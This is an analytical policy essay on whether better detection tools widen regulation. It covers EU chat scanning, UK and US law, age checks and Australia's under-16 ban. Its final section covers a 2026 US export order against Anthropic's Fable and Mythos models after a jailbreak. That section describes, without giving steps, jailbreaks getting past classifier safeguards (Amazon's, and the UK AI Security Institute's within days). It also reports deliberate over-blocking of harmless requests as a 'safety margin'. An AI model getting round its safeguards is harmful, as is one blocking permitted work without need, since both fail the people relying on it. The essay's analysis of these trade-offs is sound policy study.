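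The Council also worries that companies could find less material than they do now if they search only individual users, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. A compromise in September would have required companies to write "search plans" covering specific parts of a service or, where possible, individual users. The plans would apparently have described the detection technology and the safeguards against errors, but even Germany's negotiators weren't sure what "search plans" meant. Alexandersson (2026), in *Chat Control 2*, reports that in October the Irish Presidency said it had no mandate to accept Parliament's position that orders for private messages should cover only suspects.

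Parliament's negotiators say the law leaves them little choice. Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator, told Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, that a text allowing mass surveillance would be illegal and would not survive in court. The Council's own lawyers partly support her. Meister reports that they objected to an earlier compromise because it still involved a general search of private communications, an objection that, like hers, does not depend on how often the software is wrong. They saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content.

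The governments disagree about how much scanning to allow. According to a leaked German cable of 18 November, summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, at least nine countries want to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming. Some others want only known images. France and Hungary regard grooming as a red line, and France considers leaving out encrypted messages a concession to Parliament.

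The institutions provisionally agreed in the spring to exclude encrypted content, but that concession may not last. A proposal leaked on 1 December would remove the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the voluntary scheme, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. Negotiators were also discussing whether to combine voluntary scanning with broader compulsory orders. Konstantin Macher, of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft, called it ridiculous to present this combination as a compromise.

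On the same day, nearly 600 security and privacy scientists published an open letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a negotiating mandate. Reuter's article that afternoon reported no decision and described agreement at the next talks, on 8 December, as far from certain. If the talks fail, the temporary rules will continue until April 2028.

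### The case for scanning everyone

Child-protection organisations point out that many victims cannot report the abuse. A small child may not understand it, and the abuser may be a parent. In such cases, a picture on a company's server may be the only evidence that reaches anyone outside the home. A rule that allows scanning only after the police have a suspect would miss abusers whom the police would have identified through a scan.

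They also think that searching for known images is not enough. A match usually identifies somebody who has shared an old picture, which matters to victims whose pictures have circulated for years. But a new picture may show a child who is still being abused, and detecting grooming may prevent the abuse altogether. The tools that detect new pictures and grooming are less accurate, but they could therefore be more valuable for rescuing children. In December 2025, a coalition of children's rights groups called for a permanent legal basis covering every form of abuse, including grooming.

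Experience with encryption supports their concern. NCMEC's reports about the EU fell by about 30% in 2024, to 950,000, and those from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 to 344,000. NCMEC attributes the fall partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse material. Unless abuse fell just as quickly, the police were learning of a smaller share of it. Reports of grooming, however, rose from about 7,700 in 2022 to 106,000 in 2024.

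When the temporary rules were about to lapse, Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026) warned that Europe was switching off its detection, and cited a letter signed by more than 245 organisations. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, had expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, argues that matching known images is effective and protects privacy. The software compares numbers, and nobody looks at a picture that doesn't match.

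The number of children protected by scanning is harder to determine, because many countries sent the Commission incomplete data or none, and most did not say how many reports were good enough to investigate. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. Austria received 18,276 and identified six children from NCMEC's reports. This figure understates the benefit, since reports can help stop an offender or get a picture removed even when no victim is identified. Finland identified 1,045 child victims that year, though police may have found some of them in other ways.

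The case for scanning therefore rests on a strong need but weaker measured results. It also doesn't justify every kind of scanning. Someone could accept hash matching for everyone, because reviewers see few innocent people's messages, and still reject grooming detection, because reviewers may read private conversations that turn out to be harmless.

### Accuracy as a legal condition in Britain

British law ties scanning orders to the accuracy of the tools. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse content, including in private messages. Ofcom or a body it appoints must first accredit the technology against minimum standards of accuracy, which a government minister must approve and publish. Ofcom must also obtain an expert report on the service and conclude that the order is necessary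 and proportionate, taking into account factors such as how common the material is on that service.

This is close to what supporters of better measurement recommend, but a better detector would widen the government's power. Ofcom cannot order a company to use a tool until one meets the standard, but after that it can order the company to run the tool over the messages of people nobody suspects.

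The accuracy standard also doesn't settle the dispute about encryption. A client-side scanner could make very few mistakes and still give attackers a new way into the phone. Ministers told Parliament in September 2023 that Ofcom would use the power only where technically feasible, but they kept the power in the Act. Ofcom can also require a company to use its best endeavours to develop or find a suitable tool.

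Ofcom consulted on the accuracy standards from December 2024 to March 2025, and considered audits of the developers' evidence and independent performance tests. When the consultation closed, Ofcom had accredited no technology and issued no notices under section 121. The Act gives Ofcom the power to order the use of accredited technology, but Ofcom cannot use that power until a minister has published the standards.

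The US Congress is considering using lawsuits to put pressure on companies. *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* (Mullin, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley had the STOP CSAM Act added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July. Congress will probably vote in the week of 7 December 2026 on the final bill, which could include the act. The version of the act introduced in 2025 would let victims sue companies that knowingly or recklessly hosted abuse material or helped people to exploit children. It set no accuracy standard and did not require scanning.

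Supporters want victims to be able to sue companies that ignore abuse. EFF fears that courts could treat offering encryption as reckless. The 2025 bill gave companies a defence if they could not remove the material without compromising encryption, but EFF objected that they would have to prove this in expensive lawsuits. A company might start scanning or give up encryption to avoid the risk of a lawsuit.

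### Whether accuracy widens the search

Mass scanning spread after Microsoft helped to develop PhotoDNA in 2009, as the opposite hypothesis predicts. At the false alarm rate estimated above for Microsoft, one person could review a year's false alarms in a day. If there were 11.7 million false alarms a year and each took a minute to review, Microsoft would need about 110 full-time reviewers. It could afford them, but its customers might not accept people spending their days looking at strangers' private pictures.

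Accuracy can also weaken the legal objection to searching everyone. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held that letting a police dog sniff a traveller's luggage was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, largely because the sniff disclosed only whether drugs were present. A perfect hash matcher could be defended on similar grounds, since it would disclose nothing about a harmless message. The preamble to the EU regulation, however, states that permanent, general and indiscriminate monitoring of all users' communications interferes with their right to confidentiality, and it makes no exception for accurate tools.

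The hypothesis seems right about what companies can practically do, but only partly right about what legislators will permit. Parliament's position in March 2026 fits it well, and section 121 fits it almost perfectly. But France and Hungary insist on detecting grooming, which has some of the weakest accuracy figures. Parliament's negotiators now want a judge's approval even for matching known images, although that task has the strongest figures.

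## Age checks online, from Reno to under-16 bans

The US Supreme Court struck down a law setting age limits for online sexual material in 1997, when few websites could check a visitor's age, and upheld another in 2025, when many could. The second ruling relied surprisingly little on better age checks, so the two cases support the measurement claim less strongly than their outcomes suggest.

### A rule for children that silenced adults

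The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send "indecent" material to anyone known to be under 18, or to display "patently offensive" material online where minors could see it. Offenders faced up to two years in prison. Adults had a constitutional right to most of this material, because the First Amendment excludes only obscenity, a narrower category.

The law at issue in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997) was written as a targeted rule, restricting only what reached children, but seven U.S. Supreme Court justices concluded that it would also silence adults. The trial court had found no effective way to learn the age of people using email, newsgroups or chat rooms. In a chat room of 100 people, at least one was probably a minor, so an adult who wrote something indecent there risked prosecution. Anyone who disliked a discussion could also threaten its participants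 with prosecution by announcing that a 17-year-old was about to join.

The Act offered a defence to people who asked for a verified credit card or an adult identification number. Commercial pornography sites already ran these checks, but a card check required a purchase or a payment to a verification agency. Most free sites could not afford that, including charities' sites with advice on safer sex or prison rape, so the defence protected pornographers better than charities. The government also had no evidence that the checks stopped minors from posing as adults.

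Some of the Court's objections had nothing to do with detection. The Act didn't define "indecent" and made no exception for material of serious value. Even if age checks had been perfect, a parent who emailed birth-control information to a 17-year-old at college could have gone to prison.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, wrote separately and tied the answer more closely to the technology. She saw the Act as an attempt to create "adult zones", which work in the physical world because a child has to walk through a door and cannot completely hide their age. Internet users could hide theirs, but O'Connor expected this to change because websites were starting to build gateways that asked for a card or an identification number, much as a bouncer checks a driving licence. "Until gateway technology is available throughout cyberspace", she wrote, nobody could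 be reasonably sure of reaching only adults. She therefore agreed that the ban on displays was invalid in 1997. She would have kept the limits on sending material when the sender knew that every recipient was a minor, because those limits did not affect other adults.

O'Connor's opinion is very close to the measurement claim. It implies that an unconstitutional rule can become acceptable in a later decade because the technology for checking ages has improved.

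### The Texas law and the 2025 ruling

In 2023 Texas passed H.B. 1181, which covers commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must check that visitors are at least 18, using government identification or "transactional data", such as records of a job or a mortgage. A trade association for the pornography industry sued.

American courts review laws that affect speech at three levels of strictness. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that it chose the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling goal, and most laws fail this test. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important goal and a law that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. Rational-basis review requires little more than a sensible reason. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age checks, while the appeals court applied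 rational-basis review and allowed them.

In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld Texas's age checks. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had joined the majority in 1997, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that states may keep children away from material that is obscene for children, and may use ordinary means to do so, such as asking for proof of age. In his view, adults therefore have no right to avoid the check, which burdens them only incidentally. He distinguished the 1997 case by describing the earlier law as a ban on speech between adults, whereas the Texas law lets adults in once they prove their age.

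Justice Elena Kagan dissented with two colleagues. She agreed that protecting children from this material was a compelling goal, and thought the Texas law might survive strict scrutiny. But she wanted Texas to show that it had no way of protecting children that interfered less with adults. She also rejected the comparison with showing identification at a club, because a website might keep a record of who watches pornography and sell it, and hackers might steal it.

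### Technology or doctrine

Thomas wrote at length about how the internet had changed. In 1999, only two in five American households had internet access, while by 2024, 95% of teenagers had access to a smartphone. In 2019, Pornhub alone published 1.36 million hours of new material. These facts show that children can reach more pornography, but not that websites have become better at recognising children.

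Thomas stressed how old the checks were. By 1999, users of tens of thousands of pornographic sites were proving their age by sending a verification service a copy of their passport or driving licence. If that is right, Texas could have passed much the same law about 25 years earlier.

Cost still matters. The trial court in the Texas case found that checks would cost a site at least $40,000 per 100,000 visitors, or 40 cents each. A charity running a free site might be no more able to afford that than similar charities were in 1997. Texas avoided the problem by regulating only commercial sites with a large share of sexual material. Congress could have drawn a similar line in 1996, because pornography sites were the ones that could already check credit cards.

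Most of the change therefore seems to come from legal doctrine and narrower drafting. The new doctrine may even reduce the importance of better tools. Under strict scrutiny, a state might have to stop demanding identity documents if a less intrusive age check were available, but intermediate scrutiny allows Texas to keep its method even if a gentler one would work just as well.

The ruling is also narrow. The Harvard Law Review article *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* points out that sexual material is the only kind that the Constitution protects for adults but not for children. The Court has refused to treat violent video games the same way. AEI's *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* argues that the decision does not cover age limits on social media. A US law to keep children off social media would probably face strong constitutional objections,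 however accurate its age checks were.

### Three ways to check an age

Australia has tested modern age checks more thoroughly than most countries. Its government paid for a trial of more than 60 technologies from 48 companies. The technologies used three main methods.

A document check reads a date of birth from a passport or another official record. It can tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old if the document is genuine and belongs to the person using it. But it usually reveals who the person is, and people without documents can't use it.

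Facial age estimation doesn't require a name or document. The user takes a selfie, and a program trained on many faces estimates an age from features such as skin texture and bone structure. The system reports to the website whether the user seems old enough and should then delete the picture. A few companies estimate age from voices or hand movements instead.

Age inference uses facts about a person, such as their purchases or what they do online. An account opened 16 years ago, for instance, almost certainly belongs to someone over 16. The user doesn't have to do anything, but the company has to examine their behaviour. A correction to the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* notes that Snap, the owner of Snapchat, uses behavioural information to judge age.

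### Errors near the cut-off

The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age-check products, ran the trial. Its *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) covers age estimation and draws on about 28,500 tests of facial images. The best systems were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. The results below show how well six companies' systems judged whether somebody was at least 16.

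| True age | Judged to be 16 or over | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% | 25% let in |
| 13 | 38% | 38% let in |
| 14 | 59% | 59% let in |
| 15 | 73% | 73% let in |
| 16 | 86% | 14% turned away |
| 17 | 91% | 9% turned away |
| 18 | 98% | 2% turned away |
| 19 | 94% | 6% turned away |
| 20 | 96% | 4% turned away |
| 21 and over | 99% | 1% turned away |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the systems work, because the trial left out two other companies whose systems consistently did badly at this age limit. The report's text also gives lower error rates for people aged 16 and 17 (8.5% and 2.6%) than its table of results does.

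The systems tended to overestimate ages. If they had been equally likely to overestimate or underestimate, fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would have got in.

Suppose a platform scans 1,000 users aged 15 and 9,000 aged 21 or over. It would correctly flag 267 of the 15-year-olds and wrongly flag about 130 adults, a precision of 67%. That is far higher than the imaginary message scanner's precision, because 15-year-olds are much more common than illegal messages. But the platform would miss 733 of the 15-year-olds.

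The usual remedy is a buffer. A site with a limit of 18 might accept people who look at least 21, reject those who look under 15, and send everyone in between for another check. The report calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact limit without a buffer or some tolerance for error. For a limit of 16, it suggests a pass mark of 19 or more. A platform that did this would keep out many more 15-year-olds, but it would also ask for further proof from many 16- and 17-year-olds, who are legally allowed in and may not have a passport or driving licence.

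Some groups would face more mistakes than others. The trial found lower accuracy for older adults, people who were not white, and women and girls near the age limits. Indigenous Australians were underrepresented in the data companies used to train their systems.

The Australian government's summary, *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*, was much more positive, calling age checks "practical and achievable". The Free Speech Union of Australia objects that the trial had only one peer reviewer, whom the trial team chose, and that some people involved resigned in protest. These complaints are reasonable, but a team that wanted to make the technology look good would hardly have invented the published error rates.

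### Australia's ban came before the results

Australia's parliament passed its ban on social media accounts for under-16s in November 2024 and gave platforms about a year to prepare. The government had announced funding for a trial of age-checking technology that May, but legislators voted without its results. The trial's preliminary findings, released in June 2025, contained no accuracy figures, according to The Guardian's *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban*. The full report followed at the end of August. Biometric Update's *Australia releases Age Assurance Technology Trial final report* reports that some lawmakers wanted to reconsider the ban, while the communications minister, Anika Wells, promised to press ahead. The ban took effect on 10 December 2025.

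Measured accuracy therefore cannot explain why Australia adopted the ban. Legislators may have been encouraged by the expectation that age checks would work, since commercial products already existed, but they adopted the ban before finding out how well the checks worked.

Australia's law allows for imperfect tools. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, and face fines of up to A$49.5 million if they don't. Children and parents face no penalty. Platforms can't require government identification as the only proof of age, so they must offer an alternative, such as facial estimation, even though it makes errors near 16.

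Early evidence on compliance is hard to interpret. In January 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, who enforces the ban, said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts belonging to under-16s. This shows that companies acted on a large scale, but one child can have several accounts, and the figure leaves out children whom the platforms missed or who opened new accounts with a false age.

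Snap said it had locked or disabled more than 415,000 Australian accounts by the end of January. Some of these users had told Snapchat they were under 16, so the company needed no detection tool to find them. Snap warned that facial estimation would let some under-16s through and lock out some older users, and the trial's figures suggest the same. The first closures probably included the easiest cases, and children now have a reason to lie about their age.

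### What adults and teenagers gained or lost

The Texas law restricts adults less than the 1996 law would have, because they can still publish and view sexual material after an age check. But courts blocked the 1996 law's indecency provisions almost immediately, so the Texas law was a new burden compared with the freedom adults had before 2023.

Australian adults can keep their social media accounts, but some have to prove their age, and the check may leave a record. Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible* reports that some companies in the trial were building tools that would let police, regulators or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. Age estimation can reduce this risk if companies actually delete the pictures, so regulators have a good reason to prefer it to document checks where some errors are tolerable.

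Age checks have made a blanket rule for teenagers easier to enforce. The Australian ban uses age as a proxy for the risk of harm, so it covers a 15-year-old who uses social media to talk to cousins as well as one who is being bullied there. A perfect age check would enforce the ban on both. To write a narrower rule, legislators would need to know which features, contacts or patterns of use harm children, and an age check cannot measure that.

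## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic changed the software that detects misuse.

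This fits the measurement claim less well than it first appears. Two separate tools were missing: a way to tell foreign users from Americans, and a way to judge how serious a failure of the models' safeguards was. The lack of a nationality check explains why Americans lost access, but not why the government wanted to cut off the rest of the world.

### Eighteen days in June

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's main account of the episode, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describes Mythos as better than any other model and nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and offered Fable, with much stronger safeguards, to the public.

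Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government had called at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive,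 Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reproduces its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

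| From | Customers who could use Fable 5 | Customers who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | the public | selected partners |
| 12 June | none | none |
| 26 June | none | selected US organisations |
| 1 July | the public, worldwide | selected US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated to add others |

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The government had already let more than 100 companies and federal agencies resume using Mythos, the version with weaker safeguards, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. These organisations were easy to identify, and some defended critical infrastructure, so they had a strong case for early access. By contrast, Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

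Officials accepted a more dangerous product once they knew who would be using it, which supports the measurement claim. They needed only a list of names, not new technology. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### Telling foreign users from Americans

Anthropic said it shut the models down completely because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. This explanation is plausible, though it comes from the company itself. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but it can't show that an engineer in Ohio is French. The legal definition of a foreign person also excludes lawful permanent residents, so Anthropic would have had to check immigration status as well as citizenship. It might eventually have done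 this by asking for documents, as some age-check companies do, but it could not have set that up in one evening.

A perfect nationality check would have let Americans keep both models, but the order would still have fit its stated purpose poorly. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Most foreigners have nothing to do with military intelligence, and a capable spy could probably use an American's account.

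Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 million of a model's 100 million users are foreign, and that 6,000 of those work for a hostile intelligence service. Shutting off everyone has a precision of 0.006%. Shutting off only the foreigners has the large benefit of sparing 40 million people, but its precision is still only 0.01%. To be much more precise, the government would need to know what people were using the model for, or be confident that the safeguards would stop dangerous uses no matter who attempted them.

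### Judging how serious the failure was

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets around its safeguards. Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unlock, and the two sides disagreed sharply about this one. Sacks described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said the flaws it had exposed in other software were minor and already known.

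Anthropic tried to settle the matter by giving the same tasks to weaker models, and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce, including its small Haiku 4.5. If a criminal could get the same help from an older model, the jailbreak added almost no danger.

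Anthropic ran this comparison itself, with its newest product at stake. But it had some outside support from more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, who signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

But officials could accept the comparison and still be worried. It covered only what one jailbreak had obtained, and they may have been thinking about what the next one would obtain. Fable's safeguards hold back much more capability than an older model's do. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies AI risks, made the case for the government's concern, arguing that Fable could pose foreseeable risks to national security if people could easily jailbreak its safeguards. Jassy's warning also suggests another reading of the test results, which is that the older models may have been too dangerous as well.

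Anthropic argued that companies had no agreed way to rank jailbreaks and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | existing tools or weaker models can do the same | it greatly speeds up even experts |
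| Breadth | it works only for narrow tasks | it works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | it takes skill and many attempts | it works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | finding it takes specialist knowledge | it is already widely known online |

IT Brief New Zealand reported that the resulting scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. On Anthropic's account, the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on capability gain and breadth.

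A scale like this would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides were arguing without a common vocabulary. But its definition of capability gain has a weakness. If every company's models became able to plan a serious attack, a jailbreak that unlocked this ability in one of them would score low, even though the attack would do just as much damage. The companies drafting the scale also sell the products it would grade. And someone would still have to decide how much risk justifies withdrawing a model. Anthropic warned that applying the government's June standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

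### Classifiers and their safety margin

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that the case for a ban on all foreign access depended on whether Anthropic's filters worked. If they reliably stopped dangerous answers, the government had little reason to keep foreigners from using Fable for everything else.

The most important filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine users' requests and the model's answers during a conversation. When a classifier detects a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, it blocks Fable from responding, and a less capable model, Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. But a defender looking for a flaw to repair may make the same request as an attacker looking for one to exploit.

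Anthropic therefore blocks more than it needs to. Its classifiers stop requests that are clearly harmful, requests that could be either harmful or defensive, and some that are probably harmless. The company calls this last group a "safety margin". It is meant to ensure that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only material that was unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic says this is what happened with the jailbreak in Amazon's report. It would be more worried by a narrow jailbreak that unlocked one harmful behaviour, and most worried by a universal one that unlocked a range of them.

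A wider margin lowers precision. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests about cybersecurity are harmful (all figures here are invented). A classifier with a narrow margin might block 950 of the harmful requests and 4,000 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it might block 995 harmful requests and 40,000 harmless ones. The number of harmful requests that get through falls from 50 to 5, but precision falls from 19% to 2.4%.

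Anthropic gave Fable a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. At launch, before the dispute began, it admitted that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". It also kept customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and many businesses dislike that kind of data retention.

During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often.

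Anthropic had made the tool catch more harmful requests and also more harmless ones, so a better ability to tell them apart was not why the government lifted its order. The company's wider blocking of requests replaced the government's blanket ban. This was a much smaller burden on most users but an extra one for programmers.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old safeguards, whose failure had prompted the order, and the new ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

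The UK AI Security Institute had more success against the safeguards. Within a few hours it developed a jailbreak for the launch version that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. After about two days it had extended the method to malicious tasks with several steps. Anthropic maintains that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both accounts may be true, but together they suggest that a skilled team can get past strong safeguards within days.

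### When a better classifier narrowed the block

The biology restrictions show more clearly what better tools can do. Anthropic had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, because harmless and harmful research can look alike. Scientists who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic could have delayed the whole model until it had a better classifier, but it released the model with a crude one.

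Over the next several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to block, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. On 7 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model had fallen by about 85% in its tests. People could now ask Fable about symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model was still unusable for professional research. Anthropic planned to vet researchers for that work instead.

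This is the best support for the measurement claim in the episode. Anthropic wanted to allow the harmless questions, and it did so once its classifier could recognise them. But a company that blocks a paying customer by mistake may lose that customer, so it has a much stronger incentive than a government department to narrow its own rules. Anthropic also did the measuring itself and published no figure for how many dangerous requests the new classifier missed.

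A block can become narrower because the rule changed rather than because the tool improved, as a later release shows. Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that people writing code with the new model could expect around 60% fewer interruptions from its cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that let people use the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. Finding flaws was the main thing the jailbroken Fable had done in Amazon's report, and within months Anthropic was offering it as an ordinary feature.

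### A blunt legal tool

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

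The letter to Anthropic was far broader. It relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. Fable users send questions over the internet and get answers, but they never receive the model's source code or its weights (the numbers that make up the model). In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a weak reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on huge numbers of its answers, because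 export law doesn't treat the mere possibility of such copying as a release of the technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

One reading of the episode is that the government used export law, a blunt tool, because it was the only fast power it had. Export law sorts people by nationality and destination, as it did in the 1990s fight over encryption, and has no ready way to permit one kind of question and forbid another.

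This has some merit, but the 12 June letter could have been narrower even without a new detection tool. The military intelligence regulation applies to a defined set of countries, so Lutnick could have named those countries instead of barring all foreigners. Two weeks later he used the same authority to exempt listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Officials were working in a hurry, and they may have feared that spies would sign up from other countries.

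Mayer Brown expects that the department could do better once officials have identified the technical features that worry them. They could then publish a control with thresholds that apply to every developer, which would be close to what supporters of better measurement want.

### A political quarrel

The other reading is that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier that year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration responded by putting it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

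Sacks denied that the earlier dispute had anything to do with the order. In the post that Reece (2026) quotes, Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" because Anthropic would not cooperate with a reasonable safety request. Reece, a blogger, thought the mistrust must have influenced the decision anyway.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said it did so at the government's request. This is some evidence that the government wasn't only trying to hurt Anthropic, since it should then have left OpenAI alone. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the limited release that officials had not singled out Anthropic.

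It answers only part of the question. OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its launch, with a threat of criminal penalties. The reason may be a grudge, or Anthropic may have turned down a request it had received. The public record doesn't settle which, but either way the government was reacting partly to a company's behavior, which tests of a model don't measure.

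The lack of a severity test probably still mattered, because it let each side believe its own version of the facts. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed the Trump administration for this gap. He told Politico, in remarks carried by PYMNTS, that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed, which led to an "almost vibes-based system". Khan served the other party, but his criticism usefully corrects the measurement claim, because governments partly choose how much they can measure.

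### Voluntary review and de facto licensing

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that was supposed to put measurement first. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The executive order stated that nothing in this part authorised a mandatory licensing system.

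As written, this arrangement is fairly targeted, since it would leave most models alone. But the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic weeks before the deadline for the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6, a step the company described as voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

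Critics at think tanks on the left and right concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer, so companies are no longer free to refuse. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had also concluded that the supposedly voluntary programme was really a system of compulsory approval.

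The administration finished its framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that various officials, rather than a single agency, would review models, and that the government would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed records of who had access. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, listed what the public still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent.

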